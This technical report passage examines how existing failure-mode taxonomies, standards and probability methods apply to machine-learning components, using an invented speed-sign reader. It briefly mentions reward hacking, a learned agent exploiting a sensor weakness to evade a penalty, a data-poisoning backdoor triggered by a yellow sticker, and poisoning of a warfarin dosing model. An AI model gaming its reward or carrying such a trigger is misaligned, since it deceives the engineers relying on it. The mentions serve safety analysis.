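Repairing a learned component also differs from repairing ordinary code. Programmers who add missing logic to a flight-plan program may introduce a new bug, but they can check which functions use the changed lines, so they know where to look. When engineers retrain the sign reader with pictures of snowy signs, any of its parameters may change, which may also change its answers for signs without snow. Suppose the old version reads 9,900 of 10,000 test signs correctly and the new one reads 9,930. The retraining may have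 corrected 30 errors and caused none, or corrected 80 and caused 50. The totals are the same in both cases, so the engineers have to compare the two versions sign by sign.

Adelard considers new errors likely after such a change and says that nobody can predict its effects except in the simplest models. Even the order of the training examples can matter. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that engineers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining. Both sources reason from how training works, and neither measures how many errors a typical retraining introduces.

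### Do catalogues of failures list causes, modes or effects?

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard compiled an early catalogue of failures, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. At the time, researchers had published more than 200 papers on attacks in two years. The catalogue lists 11 intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and six unintentional ones, in which a system produces an outcome that is "formally correct but completely unsafe". This definition of unintentional failure fits a system that pursues a badly chosen objective better than it fits a sign reader that mistakes a 30 for an 80.

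*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) contains a more recent catalogue, an "AI-FMEA", that links failure modes to their causes, the signals that reveal them and engineering controls. It covers data, models, tools, operating conditions, organizations, attackers and governance, with additions for systems that plan and act on their own.

Both catalogues use the term "failure mode" more broadly than a risk analyst would. The table sorts a sample of their entries into modes, causes and effects, as defined in risk analysis.

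| Entry | Catalogue | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning attack | 2019 | Cause | An attacker contaminates the training data |
| Distributional shift | 2019 | Cause | The environment in use differs from the one in testing |
| Incomplete testing | 2019 | Indirect cause | It lets a weakness reach users but does not create it |
| Reward hacking | 2019 | Cause and mode | The system acts in unintended ways because its stated objective is wrong |
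| Side effects | 2019 | Effect | The system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal |
| Model stealing | 2019 | Effect | The owner loses control of the model, though every output may be correct |
| Label noise | 2026 | Cause | Some training labels are wrong |
| Shortcut learning | 2026 | Cause | The model relies on a misleading feature |
| Hallucination | 2026 | Mode | The output is plausible but false |
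| Timeout | 2026 | Mode | No output arrives in time |

None of the six unintentional failures in the 2019 list specifies whether an output is missing, late or wrong, which is reasonable in a list for developers. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft changed its development process because of the list and now requires its engineers to analyse the threats to a machine-learning system before they deploy it. But an analyst who copied the entries into a fault tree would count some events twice, as with the older lists for written code, because "label noise" and "the sign reader reports 80 instead of 30" can be the same event.

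The 2026 catalogue also separates two kinds of change in the data. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when the first snow falls. In *concept drift*, the right answer for the same input changes, as it would for the sign reader if a country switched from miles to kilometres per hour but kept some of the old signs' numbers and design. More pictures can help the sign reader handle snow, but the change of units would make the old labels wrong.

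Intentional failures raise a separate problem for risk analysis because they do not depend on chance inputs. An analyst can estimate from weather records how often snow falls on signs, but an attacker looks for an input that the network gets wrong. In seven of the 11 attacks, the attacker does not even violate the usual technical rules of access. For example, someone can put a sticker on a speed-limit sign without touching the car. Siva Kumar and colleagues also cite an experiment on a system that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Malicious records inserted at a rate of 8% changed the recommended dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

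Two other proposals from 2026 separate causes from consequences more deliberately. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) adapts the meetings in which hospital staff review what went wrong with a patient's care. It divides each case into a trigger, a mechanism, a clinical pathway and a corrective action. In its example, the trigger is a patient whose medicines interact, the mechanism is a gap between detecting a problem and acting on it, the clinical pathway is an inappropriate recommendation, and the corrective action is an automatic interaction check with a pharmacist's review. This scheme separates the condition that exposed a weakness from the weakness itself. But it puts the inappropriate recommendation, which a risk analyst would call the failure mode, under the same heading as its effects on care.

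Adelard's model consists of causes, "pathologies" and symptoms. A pathology is an unwanted behaviour, such as hallucination, that can lead to an error, and a symptom is an observable sign of it. Some pathologies have no visible symptom, because a wrong answer can look plausible. The DIGREL group had made the same distinction between plausible and implausible wrong results for reactor protection software. Adelard also lists "data drift" as a pathology, although risk analysis defines a change in the data as a cause. Adelard recommends further research to build a broad list of pathologies, with guidewords that analysts could use to search for hazards.

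### Analysing the development process

Many causes of failure arise before the component exists, so an analyst can examine the process that produces it. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) do this with a *process FMEA*, a form of FMEA from manufacturing. It lists how each production step can go wrong, such as a machine tightening a bolt too loosely, instead of how the finished product can fail. Most of the team works at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks.

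They divide machine-learning development into eleven steps:

1. Collect data requests
2. Collect data
3. Ingest data, which means importing them into storage
4. Validate data
5. Preprocess data
6. Train the model
7. Tune the model
8. Analyse the model
9. Deploy the model
10. Validate the model
11. Analyse feedback on the model

A template lists possible failures and remedies for each step, and a team can adapt them to its own project. The table applies some of them to the sign reader.

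| Step | Potential failure | Suggested remedy | In the sign reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data requests | The request is incomplete | Define the problem clearly and align the request with the project's goals | Nobody asks for electronic signs |
| Collect data | Collection is late, so the data are out of date | Set limits on place, season and time of day | Photographers miss the winter |
| Ingest data | Readings from different sensors do not match in time | Time-stamp and synchronize the readings | A picture gets the location of the previous sign |
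| Validate data | Anomalies go unnoticed | Check automatically for outliers, missing values and duplicates | The same picture appears in the collection hundreds of times |

The team ranks the failures by a priority number, calculated as in the FMEA of the autonomous ship. Schmitt and colleagues say that machine-learning experts already know most of the remedies but tend to use them after a model has performed badly. With their method, developers consider the remedies in advance, in a format familiar to safety engineers. They also found that existing standards call for analysis of the development process but give little guidance on how to do it.

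Each failure in this template is both a failure mode of a development step and a failure cause for the finished component. For example, "incomplete data collected" describes how step 2 went wrong and helps explain why the car later misreads a sign.

But the basic event in the car's fault tree must be the misreading itself, not "incomplete data collected." The developers either collected enough pictures or they did not, so incomplete collection is not something that happens with some probability each time the car passes a sign. A gap in the collection makes a misreading more likely under certain conditions, and the probability in the fault tree must depend on those conditions. The ML FMEA can help reduce that probability but does not estimate it.

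### Random failures, systematic failures and insufficiencies

IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, divides failures into two classes. *Random hardware failures* result from physical degradation and occur at unpredictable times, as when a memory chip in the sign reader wears out. *Systematic failures*, which include software failures, result from a mistake in design, manufacture or operation and recur in the same circumstances until someone corrects the mistake.

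A trained network with fixed parameters gives the same output for the same input, so by this definition its failures are systematic too. Adelard agrees in principle but considers it more practical to treat the failures as stochastic, that is, as if they occurred by chance, because engineers can't describe in advance all the pictures that the network will misread. The specialists at Brookhaven's workshop took the same position on ordinary software. Treating the failures this way does not make them random in the sense of IEC 61508, because nothing in the network has worn out. The network's scores do not make it random either, since a score of 0.6 for "80" is the result of a fixed calculation.

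The two classes don't cover every failure. The sign reader may be unable to read a sign through heavy rain even if it has no worn part and its developers followed every instruction. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, uses the term *functional insufficiencies* for such cases. An insufficiency of specification means the developers left something, such as electronic signs, out of the description of what the system should do. A performance insufficiency means the system cannot do what the description requires well enough, as with the sign in heavy rain. Neither kind is limited to machine learning, since an ordinary camera can also be too weak for the job.

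ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies both approaches to learned components in cars. It addresses malfunctions by extending ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hardware faults and systematic errors, and functional insufficiencies by extending ISO 21448. It defines an "AI system" as any item or element that uses one or more AI models. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) points out that this definition is narrower than the one in the EU's AI Act.

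One component can therefore fall under several standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates a battery's charge, explains that conventional code that prepares data for a model stays under ISO 26262, even within an AI system. In the sign reader, ISO 26262 would cover the code that cuts out the sign, and ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the network. Wrong labels are harder to classify. They look like a systematic error if annotators ignored correct instructions, but like an insufficiency of specification if the instructions never mentioned "end of 80" signs.

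ISO/PAS 8800 also defines a chain of cause and effect, which *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) quotes. A triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency. This results in an "AI error", which can then propagate through the system. For the sign reader, the chain could look like this:

1. Snow covers part of a "30" sign. This is the triggering condition.
2. The network has learned from no such pictures. This is the functional insufficiency.
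3. The network gives "80" the highest score. This is the AI error.
4. The cruise control accepts 80 as the limit, and the car drives too fast.

In risk analysis, the first two steps together are called the failure cause, the third is the failure mode and the fourth is the effect. The flight-plan failure had the same structure, with an unusual plan as the trigger and missing logic as the fault. The chain therefore applies to both written and learned software, as long as someone can identify its second step.

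That identification is difficult in practice. *Output Type Before Quality* examines methods meant to explain a model's behaviour, using a driving model and 1,996 real video clips altered in seven ways. One widely used method, SHAP, ranks the features of an input by their contribution to a result. In one failure that gave no warning, the cause was a change in brightness, but SHAP ranked it eighth, below features of the car's path and the traffic scenario. This one example does not show how often SHAP is wrong. The paper's broader objection is that the standard requires a chain from cause to effect, and even a perfect ranking is only a list of features.

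ISO/PAS 8800 requires each project to make its own argument that a learned component is safe enough. ISO writes that the technology varies too widely and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document includes sections on analysing the safety of datasets and on approving a model again after retraining. Other standards still cover the analysis of hazards to the whole vehicle. In February 2026, ISO/PAS 8800 entered ISO's stage for documents due for revision. A broader series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is in preparation, and comments on a draft of its third part closed in April 2026.

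### Scarce data and shared causes in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants rarely have accidents, so there are few real examples from which a network could learn to recognize one. One survey gave the data source for 76 applications of machine learning in the industry, and 67% of these used simulated data. Håkansson and Blackett, who compiled 335 references to such applications, warn that simulations can differ from real plants and need continual comparison with measurements. Adelard adds that even detailed simulations are simplified, and that engineers do not understand well how small differences in the data affect a trained model. It therefore expects that confidence in a model trained only on simulated data will be hard to build.

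Real plants produce plenty of sensor data, but most of it shows normal operation. Håkansson and Blackett say this imbalance can make a model worse at recognizing rare events. For example, if 10 of 100,000 records show a failing pump, a model that classifies every record as normal is right 99.99% of the time but never detects a failure. Developers can compensate by repeating the rare cases or leaving out some of the normal ones, but repeating the same ten records doesn't show the model any new ways a pump can fail.

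The Swedish review sorts the obstacles to wider use into problems with data and difficulty seeing how a model reaches its answers. It draws mainly on published literature, and much of it concerns tools for analysts and maintenance staff rather than components that control a reactor. Adelard addresses the safety of plant systems more directly. It concludes that nobody can currently show that a learned component is as reliable as conventional technology, so the rest of the system must tolerate its failures or detect them and recover.

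Backup components help only if they do not fail for the same reason. Adelard points out that many identical learned systems can all fail through one systematic fault, just as the two flight-plan processors did. Developers can train several versions on different parts of the data, but the effect on their errors is unpredictable, and all of them can inherit the same incorrect data or incomplete requirements. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest using at least three components that have different models, different training data and different development teams, or that use different kinds of input. For speed limits, one such input could be a digital map, which is unaffected by snow on a sign. At roadworks, however, the temporary limit may appear only on the sign.

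A monitor that warns of unfamiliar inputs can have the same problem as a backup. It learns from the training data which pictures count as familiar. If those data misrepresent road conditions, the network may misread a sign and the monitor may fail to raise an alarm. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such monitors at present.

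## Do the existing failure modes cover the outputs of a learned component?

When the sign reader reports "80" at a "30" sign, the cruise control speeds up, whether the number came from a coding error, a wrong label or snow on the sign. The case for using the existing failure modes on learned components rests on this indifference to causes. It has four steps:

1. A failure mode describes how an output departs from the requirement, not why.
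2. A learned component delivers its output through the same interfaces as written code, for example as a number, a category or a list.
3. An output at such an interface can be missing, wrong, badly timed or unrequested, whatever produced it.
4. A learned component therefore fails in the same manners as written code, though for different reasons.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, saw no need for a different failure analysis when cars use machine learning. Some faults that seem new are faults in ordinary software. If a connection in a finished network changes at random, for instance, something has gone wrong in the software that runs the network. Faults in the network's structure, the learning algorithm or the training set are specific to machine learning. But Salay et al. argued that these faults can only raise the component's error rate, where an error is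 an incorrect output for some input, and most software failures already take that form.

Salay and colleagues applied the same reasoning to components that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. A car that loses points for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors, so that they no longer register how close it is. They call this a new type of hazard but trace it to a fault in the reward. They also found one danger that no list of output failures would include. Drivers may stop watching the road because they think the automation is smarter than it is, and this can lead to an accident even though nothing has malfunctioned.

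This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but an experiment supports the step about interfaces. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, ran real driving software in a detailed simulator. A neural network detects obstacles in laser scans, and a tracker written as ordinary code combines the detections over time. The researchers intercepted the messages between the two so that a stopped car ahead went undetected for a number of consecutive frames at the most dangerous point of the approach. They ran each case 100 times. Collisions occurred in none of the runs with 23 missed frames, 17% of the runs with 24, and all of the runs with 27.

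The researchers supplied the errors in these runs themselves, and the tracker received the same messages it would have received if the network had failed. An analyst can therefore trace the effects of a missed detection through the written code without knowing why it happened, just as with a failure in a coded function.

The experiment also complicates the first step. Missing the car in one frame departs from the requirement but does no harm, because the tracker keeps tracking the car for several frames without a new detection. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore use patterns of errors over time as the events in their fault trees, such as 24 or more misses within 56 frames.

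### An automotive list with one addition

*Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to extend a functional scheme to learned components. It adds an eighth category, "early function", to the seven in the FMEA handbook that two car-industry associations, AIAG in the United States and VDA in Germany, publish together. The examples in the table are invented and assume that the sign reader also estimates the distance to the sign.

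| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No function | The function does not work or suddenly stops | The reader reports no limit |
| Partial function | The function performs less well than it should | The reader reports "80" at a "30" sign |
| Degraded function | Performance falls over time | The distance estimates become less accurate over the years |
| Intermittent function | The function starts and stops at random | The limit appears, vanishes and reappears |
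| Unintended function | The function acts without a command or at the wrong time | The reader reports a limit where there is no sign |
| Exceeding function | The function goes above an acceptable threshold | The reader puts a sign 100 metres away when it is 40 metres away |
| Delayed function | The function acts after the intended interval | The limit arrives after the car has passed the sign |
| Early function (added) | The function acts before the intended time | The limit arrives well before it applies |

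Engineers could already record an early output under one of the original seven categories, but they might not agree on which one. For example, an early distance estimate could count as intermittent or as unintended. With the extra category for early outputs, engineers are less likely to disagree or to overlook such outputs.

The second change concerns the type of output. A *continuous* output, such as a distance, can take any value in a range, while a *categorical* output, such as a speed limit, comes from a fixed set. Campean and colleagues consider "degraded" and "exceeding" irrelevant for categorical outputs, because degraded information is then simply wrong. They put wrong categories under "partial function". That name does not suggest a wrong value, so an engineer who looks only at the name could easily overlook the most dangerous error, such as reporting a speed limit of 120 outside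 a school.

Their case study is a cruise control that adjusts a car's speed to the limits on road signs, much like the invented one in this discussion. Drivers of real cars with such a feature have complained that the car braked suddenly after detecting too low a limit, and that it missed signs. The team analysed two outputs, the speed limit and the distance to where it starts, and used processing time to judge whether an output was early or late. They treated the failures of the two outputs as independent, since the distance can be right when the limit is wrong.

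The team concluded that the categories "have worked well". But it deliberately took the position of engineers who are planning a new feature and have not yet chosen a design. It did not train a network or classify recorded errors, so the case shows only that engineers can apply the categories to a specification. Campean and colleagues describe the case as a preliminary validation and note that the applicability of the 2020 classification to AI systems "has not been tested yet".

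### Failure modes in work on trained components

Gomola and colleagues intend their newer, broader taxonomy for systems with different degrees of autonomy and for different "software implementation techniques". They based it on industry classifications, research and system models, and their case study uses a functional model of an autonomous ship. Their abstract does not mention machine learning, so the taxonomy's broad scope is not evidence that it works for trained components.

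Aviation researchers have come closer to a test, though they did not use the 2020 list. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) trained two neural networks to find and identify airport signs. The networks have different structures, and their training pictures come from two different flight simulators. A monitor written in ordinary code compares the results and marks the output as invalid if the networks name different signs or the boxes they draw around the sign overlap too little.

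Three entries from the 2020 list describe what can go wrong in this system:

- If the first network is wrong and the second disagrees, the rest of the aircraft gets no valid value.
- If the first network is right but the second is wrong, the monitor rejects a correct value.
- If both make the same mistake, the monitor accepts an incorrect value.

The threshold trades the second failure against the third. The team required the boxes to overlap by only 32% of their combined area, so that the system would give a valid output more than 95% of the time. A stricter threshold would catch more misplaced boxes but reject more good readings.

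In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) put a learned component into a fault tree. The component looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the crew. It examines 12 images in a row and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six. The fault tree gives the component two failure modes, false confirmation and failure to confirm. A miss in a single image is neither, because the component can still confirm a sign after missing it in up to six images.

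Pai also corrected an earlier fault tree for the same system, which had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. But an alert can be missing even when all the equipment is operating. An analyst who records "loss of function" would look for a broken camera or processor, and might not consider a working network that failed to recognize the sign.

Recommended practice in aviation is to leave errors in conventional software out of such trees. Pai followed this practice for the code around the network but included the network itself as a basic event.

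Engineers seem to find such entries natural. A sample hazard table in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives a learned function the failure mode "Runway not detected". An analyst could write the same for a hand-coded function.

### The 2020 list applied to the sign reader

The mapping below is original to this report and is not a published result. It applies the 28 main failure modes of Thieme and colleagues to the invented sign reader, so it tests the definitions and not a real network. Suppose the network scores ten possible speed limits, from 30 to 120 in steps of ten. The code passes on the limit with the highest score, or nothing if that score is below 0.5.

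| Where the failure can start | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Only in the code, hardware or files around the network (16) | Omission; failure in failure handling; all seven interaction failures; wrong output rate; incorrect scheduling; out of range; wrong data type; non-numerical value; wrong elements in a list; no validation |
| Also in what the network has learned (10) | Incorrect functionality; additional functionality; output at the wrong time; wrong duration; no value; incorrect value; frozen value; noisy value; correct value rejected; incorrect value accepted |
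| Nowhere in this design (2) | No voting; incorrect voting |

The 16 failures in the first row need no reinterpretation. For example, the car may load an old file of network parameters, which is an ordinary failed interaction with a file. Out-of-range values are in this row because the network can only output one of its ten limits, so a reading of 255 must come from the code. The voting failures would become possible if the manufacturer added more networks.

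Learned behaviour can produce the other ten as follows.

| Failure mode | How it can arise |
|---|---|
| Incorrect functionality | The network responds to the motorway barrier instead of the sign |
| Additional functionality | An attacker's training pictures have taught it to answer "120" whenever a sign has a yellow sticker |
| Output at the wrong time | It recognizes signs only from very close, so the limit arrives late |
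| Wrong duration | It recognizes a sign in one picture and loses it in the next |
| No value | All its scores are below 0.5, so the code passes on nothing |
| Incorrect value | It reads a "30" as an "80" |
| Frozen value | It answers "50" to every picture |
| Noisy value | If it also estimates distance, the estimate jumps by several metres |
| Correct value rejected | It reads a "30" correctly with a score of 0.45, and the code discards the reading |
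| Incorrect value accepted | It reads a "30" as an "80" with a score of 0.95, and the code passes the reading on |

The list covers everything the sign reader could do, but its ten entries are less varied than they look. For any single picture, the cruise control can receive only the right limit, a wrong limit or nothing. The barrier, the sticker and the confident misreading all count as "incorrect value", and a discarded reading counts as "no value". Many of the causes described earlier, including snow, wrong labels, a new camera and an off-by-one bug in the code, can also make the reader report the wrong limit.

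An analyst can see timing failures only by looking at a series of pictures. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second and takes ten pictures a second. A driver can read the sign from 60 metres, but the network recognizes it only from 15. The code therefore passes on no value for 45 metres, or 2.25 seconds. An analyst who counts pictures would record about 22 "no value" failures, while one who counts signs would record one late output.

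Refining "incorrect value" into "too high" and "too low" divides the 90 possible misreadings of ten speed limits into two groups of 45. A limit read as too high makes the car speed, and one read as too low makes it brake for no reason. This works because speed limits have an order. For a component that distinguishes stop signs from parking signs, "too high" has no meaning, so the analyst would have to name each confusion separately.

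### Confidence, groups of inputs, small changes and decline

Some descriptions of learned components suggest failure modes that are not on the list. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, for instance, counts brittleness and miscalibration as failures of the model. Four candidates come up often: confident errors, errors confined to one group of inputs, sensitivity to tiny changes, and decline over time. None needs a new entry, but each gives the analyst something to record beside an existing one.

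*Miscalibration* means that a model's confidence does not match how often it is right. If the sign reader gives a top score of 0.9 to 1,000 readings and only 700 are correct, it is overconfident. This is a property of the whole set, so no single reading can show it. High confidence in one wrong reading is an attribute of that error and makes it harder to catch. It is a failure mode in its own right only if the score is itself an output, as when another function needs it to decide how far to trust the reading. A score of 0.9 that should be 0.7 is then an ordinary incorrect value.

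*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies failures of AI systems by the layer in which they occur and separately records when and how each becomes observable, because half of the incidents it examined were silent. The nuclear scheme for reactor protection systems has a similar field for how a failure is discovered. The 2020 list has none, so adding one would help an analyst who uses the list for a learned component.

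Machine-learning research and risk analysis can use "failure mode" differently when errors are confined to one group of inputs. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for finding weaknesses in language models, defines a failure mode as a structured group of cases in which a model fails consistently. By that definition, "misreads snow-covered signs" is a failure mode. In risk analysis, the failure mode is misreading the sign, and snow is a condition that makes it more likely.

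*The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception in automated cars, handles such conditions by dividing the situations a car can meet into separate sets. It takes the probability of a misperception in each set and weights it by how often that set occurs. Suppose the sign reader misreads 40% of snow-covered signs and 0.1% of the others. If snow covers one sign in 1,000, it misreads about one sign in 700. On a day when snow covers half the signs, it misreads one in five, although the failure mode is the same.

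The groups of failures that *ProbeLLM* finds could still help a risk analyst discover conditions that nobody had thought of. The method compares failures with similar inputs that the model handled correctly, which shows where a weakness begins and ends. However, these conditions do not belong in the fault tree as further modes beside "incorrect value".

A network's sensitivity to tiny changes can be seen only by comparing its outputs. If two pictures of a "30" sign differ in a few pixels and the network outputs "30" for one and "80" for the other, the second output is an incorrect value. The sensitivity is part of its cause, and the changed pixels are the trigger. Sensitivity can still affect the consequences, because a sensitive network may misread scattered pictures on the way to a sign, while snow can spoil every picture in a row. In the braking model that Czarnecki and Kuwajima used,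 a given number of misses does the most harm when they are consecutive. The same failure mode, occurring the same number of times, can therefore be harmless when the failures are scattered and cause a collision when they are consecutive.

The automotive handbook lists decline over time as a failure mode, "degraded function". This suits a sensor that wears out, but a network with fixed parameters will give the same answer to the same picture in ten years' time. The share of signs it reads correctly can still decline if the signs or the camera change. In that case, the change is the cause, each misreading is an incorrect value, and the decline is a trend in how often misreadings occur.

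Campean and colleagues are therefore right that a single speed-limit reading cannot be "degraded". But dropping the category for such outputs also removes the only entry that would prompt an engineer to ask whether errors will become more frequent. A note beside "incorrect value" on the expected trend in error frequency would restore that prompt.

### A complete list can be uninformative

A list of failure modes with the single entry "the output is not as required" would cover every failure of every component, but nobody could learn anything from it. The conclusion that machine learning brings no new failure modes is open to this objection because it relies on putting all errors of learned components into one type, "incorrect output". The same objection applies to the mapping of the sign reader, because an entry as broad as "incorrect value" would cover almost any error.

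One reply is that analysts can divide the entry by consequence, as Thieme and colleagues did when they listed heading errors of 15 and 30 degrees separately. For the sign reader, an analyst might treat a reading at least 40 km/h too high as immediately dangerous. Of the 90 possible misreadings, 21 are in that class, 24 are too high by less, and 45 are too low. The single event becomes three, each leading to a different place in the fault tree. The 2020 list allows this division but gives no thresholds, so analysts have to derive them from the analysis of the accident.

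Salay seems to have found the general approach insufficient for classifiers. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) reports that Salay and other researchers introduced CFMEA, a version of FMEA for classification, to identify failure modes and risk levels in perception models. This suggests that the general entry "incorrect output" leaves much of the analysis still to be done, but it does not contradict the 2017 argument, because a specialized method can subdivide that entry without adding failure modes outside it.

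The reply is weaker when the aim is to prevent failures. Snow on a speed sign and a wrong label in the training data can both cause a network to read "30" as "80". Classifying failures by consequence will not separate these two causes, although the first calls for new pictures and the second for corrected labels. A functional classification leaves out causes on purpose, and reading a network's parameters is unlikely to reveal them, so the analyst needs a separate list of causes in the data and training.

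### "Incorrect" needs a requirement

Pai calls a response incorrect when it differs from the required one, but notes that the true relation between inputs and required outputs is usually unknown. Salay and colleagues suggest that recognizing pedestrians may be "inherently unspecifiable" because rules only partly capture human categories. Engineers can still specify part of the task. For example, if every pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, ordinary code can reject some false detections.

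People can recognize a missed pedestrian or a misread sign in a picture. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that a self-driving car's prediction and planning, unlike its perception, have no truth to compare the output with. Suppose a component gives a 20% probability that the car ahead will turn, and the car turns. That does not make the prediction wrong, because cars given that probability should turn one time in five. Czarnecki and Kuwajima would count it as an error if the component had excluded a plausible turn. For planning, they propose measuring how far an action departs from a desired policy.

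Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that even for ordinary software, analysts cannot always define the expected value, because a function may be too complex or its behaviour may change over time. Machine learning makes this problem more common, since engineers tend to use it for tasks that they cannot specify. Where no expected value exists, an analyst can still define a failure mode as the breach of a limit, such as "the planned path passes within one metre of a cyclist". Failure modes of this kind cover only the errors that someone has thought to forbid.

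Training data are a poor substitute for a requirement. Dmitriev and colleagues treat their datasets as high-level software requirements, because the data directly define what the networks do. If the data were the only requirement, their runway sign reader would count as correct whenever it repeated a mistake in its labels. They also wrote requirements for the data in words, which gives some protection because a reviewer can check the pictures against that text. The pictures must come from three named airports, show fair weather, rain, snow and fog, and include signs at distances from 10 to 16 metres. If the component missed a sign at 20 metres, which is outside that range, the network might be behaving as its training data led it to, and the insufficiency would be in the specification.

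### Networks without inner functions

The 2020 method begins by dividing a program into functions, but some networks have no such divisions. In an *end-to-end* design, one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, with no separate parts for finding the lane or planning a path. Salay and colleagues accept that researchers may find parts with distinct functions inside such a network. But those parts emerge during training, and retraining on slightly different data can change them arbitrarily, so a fault tree built on them might be out of date after the next update.

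The list of failure modes still applies despite this objection, because Thieme and colleagues treat functions at the lowest level of their analysis as black boxes. The whole network then counts as one function, whose steering angle can be too far left, too late or frozen. But the analyst can no longer trace a failure through the software. Czarnecki and Kuwajima could trace a collision in the driving system they tested back to missing braking, then to a tracker that had lost the car ahead, and then to a number of missed detections. Engineers can use that number as a target when testing the detector. With an end-to-end network, "steers left when the road is straight" is the only event in the software that the analyst can identify.

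Ordinary code also cannot catch an error inside the network, as the tracker does with missed detections. Salay and colleagues recommended that the car industry's safety standard should not encourage end-to-end designs, but their reason was that the standard assumes software has a stable hierarchy of components. For high-risk learned components in general, they suggested defining a set of known safe behaviours and letting the component choose only among them. Placing such a limit around an end-to-end network would give the analyst at least one more function to examine, with a written requirement and code that engineers can read.

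## Can these failures be given probabilities?

A fault tree can include the event "the sign reader reports 80 at a 30 sign" without a probability, but engineers then cannot use it to calculate how often the car speeds past a school. Engineers have estimated such probabilities from tests, records of past failures and models of how developers make mistakes. Each method requires assumptions, which often affect the estimate more than the data do.

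### Failure probability per demand

A *demand* is one occasion on which a function has to act, such as one drop in coolant pressure or one sign at the roadside. Let P(x) be the probability that a demand presents the input x. Let f(x) be 1 if the software fails on that input and 0 if it does not. The failure probability per demand is

p = Σ P(x) × f(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. An input here means everything that affects the result, including data stored from earlier demands. Chance enters only through P, the operational profile.

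Suppose a shutdown program fails when the pressure exactly equals the limit, because a programmer wrote "below" instead of "at or below", and also when a sensor restarts during the calculation. If the first situation occurs on one demand in 50,000, the second on one in 20,000, and the two never coincide, then the probability of failure per demand is p = 0.00002 + 0.00005 = 0.00007. Correcting the comparison would reduce p to 0.00005.

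An analyst can calculate a separate sum for each failure mode by setting f(x) to 1 only where that mode occurs. These sums add up to the total only if every failing input has exactly one mode. Entries such as "no value" and "output not in time" overlap, so a failing input may have more than one.

The formula also holds for a trained network with fixed parameters. An engineer who finds the wrong comparison in the code can describe every input it affects, but nobody can describe every input that a network misreads. The analyst therefore has to estimate p for the network from a sample of demands, as for code faults that nobody has found.

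### How many tests does a small probability need?

Suppose a program passes n tests in a row, each drawn independently from the operational profile. If its probability of failing each test is p, the probability of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability is 5%. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

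| Failure-free demands | 95% upper limit on p |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

At one simulated demand a minute, 30,000 tests take three weeks. This method is not a practical way to verify the aircraft requirement of fewer than one failure in a billion hours, because it would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft.

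A perfect program would produce the same run of successes, so the limit is not an estimate of p. A single failure in 30,000 tests raises the limit to about 1 in 6,300, and the team would need some 47,000 tests in total to get back to 1 in 10,000. It would normally correct the fault instead, but then the tests apply to an old version. Engineers who can show that a correction affects only one function may be able to keep part of the evidence. They can hardly show this for a retrained network, in which any parameter may have changed.

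The calculation assumes that the demands are independent. Running the same 300 inputs 100 times yields 30,000 successes, but they count as only 300 tests. The demands must also represent the accident context being assessed. If a risk analysis requires a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000 in each of ten accident contexts, the team needs 30,000 tests for each, or 300,000 in all. Someone also has to recognize every failure, which is hard when the labels may be wrong.

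Analysts can reduce the number of tests by counting other evidence, such as careful design reviews. In a Bayesian calculation, they first assign probabilities to the possible values of p, then update them with the test results. If they start by treating all values as equally likely, the result is very close to 3/n. If they start by giving low values of p more probability, they need fewer tests, but the result then depends partly on their opinion of the reviews.

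### What the records of nuclear plants contain

Operating plants produce real demands, so their failure records could in principle replace tests that simulate demands. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (NUREG/CR-7313, June 2026) examines whether US records are good enough for this. Two researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrote it, using both the event reports that plant owners must send to the regulator and a database called IRIS, where the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also collects reports of routine equipment problems.

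| | Reports to the regulator | IRIS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2016–2023 | 1997–2023 |
| Starting set | 1,580 reports | 2,104 events with a digital, cyber or instrumentation cause code |
| After screening | 206 by keyword, then 43 by reading | 636 potentially digital events |
| Hardware-related | 23 | 489 |
| Software-related | 20 | 178, of which 31 also involved hardware |

For each event, the researchers recorded the system, component, failure mode and cause. The main failure modes in the reports to the regulator were loss of function and wrong output. In IRIS, the most common was failure to operate, and others included lockup, loss of communication, incorrect output and spurious operation. These labels overlap, since a processor that locks up also stops communicating. The study gives no count for each mode, so an analyst cannot use it to divide a software failure probability between "no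 value" and "incorrect value".

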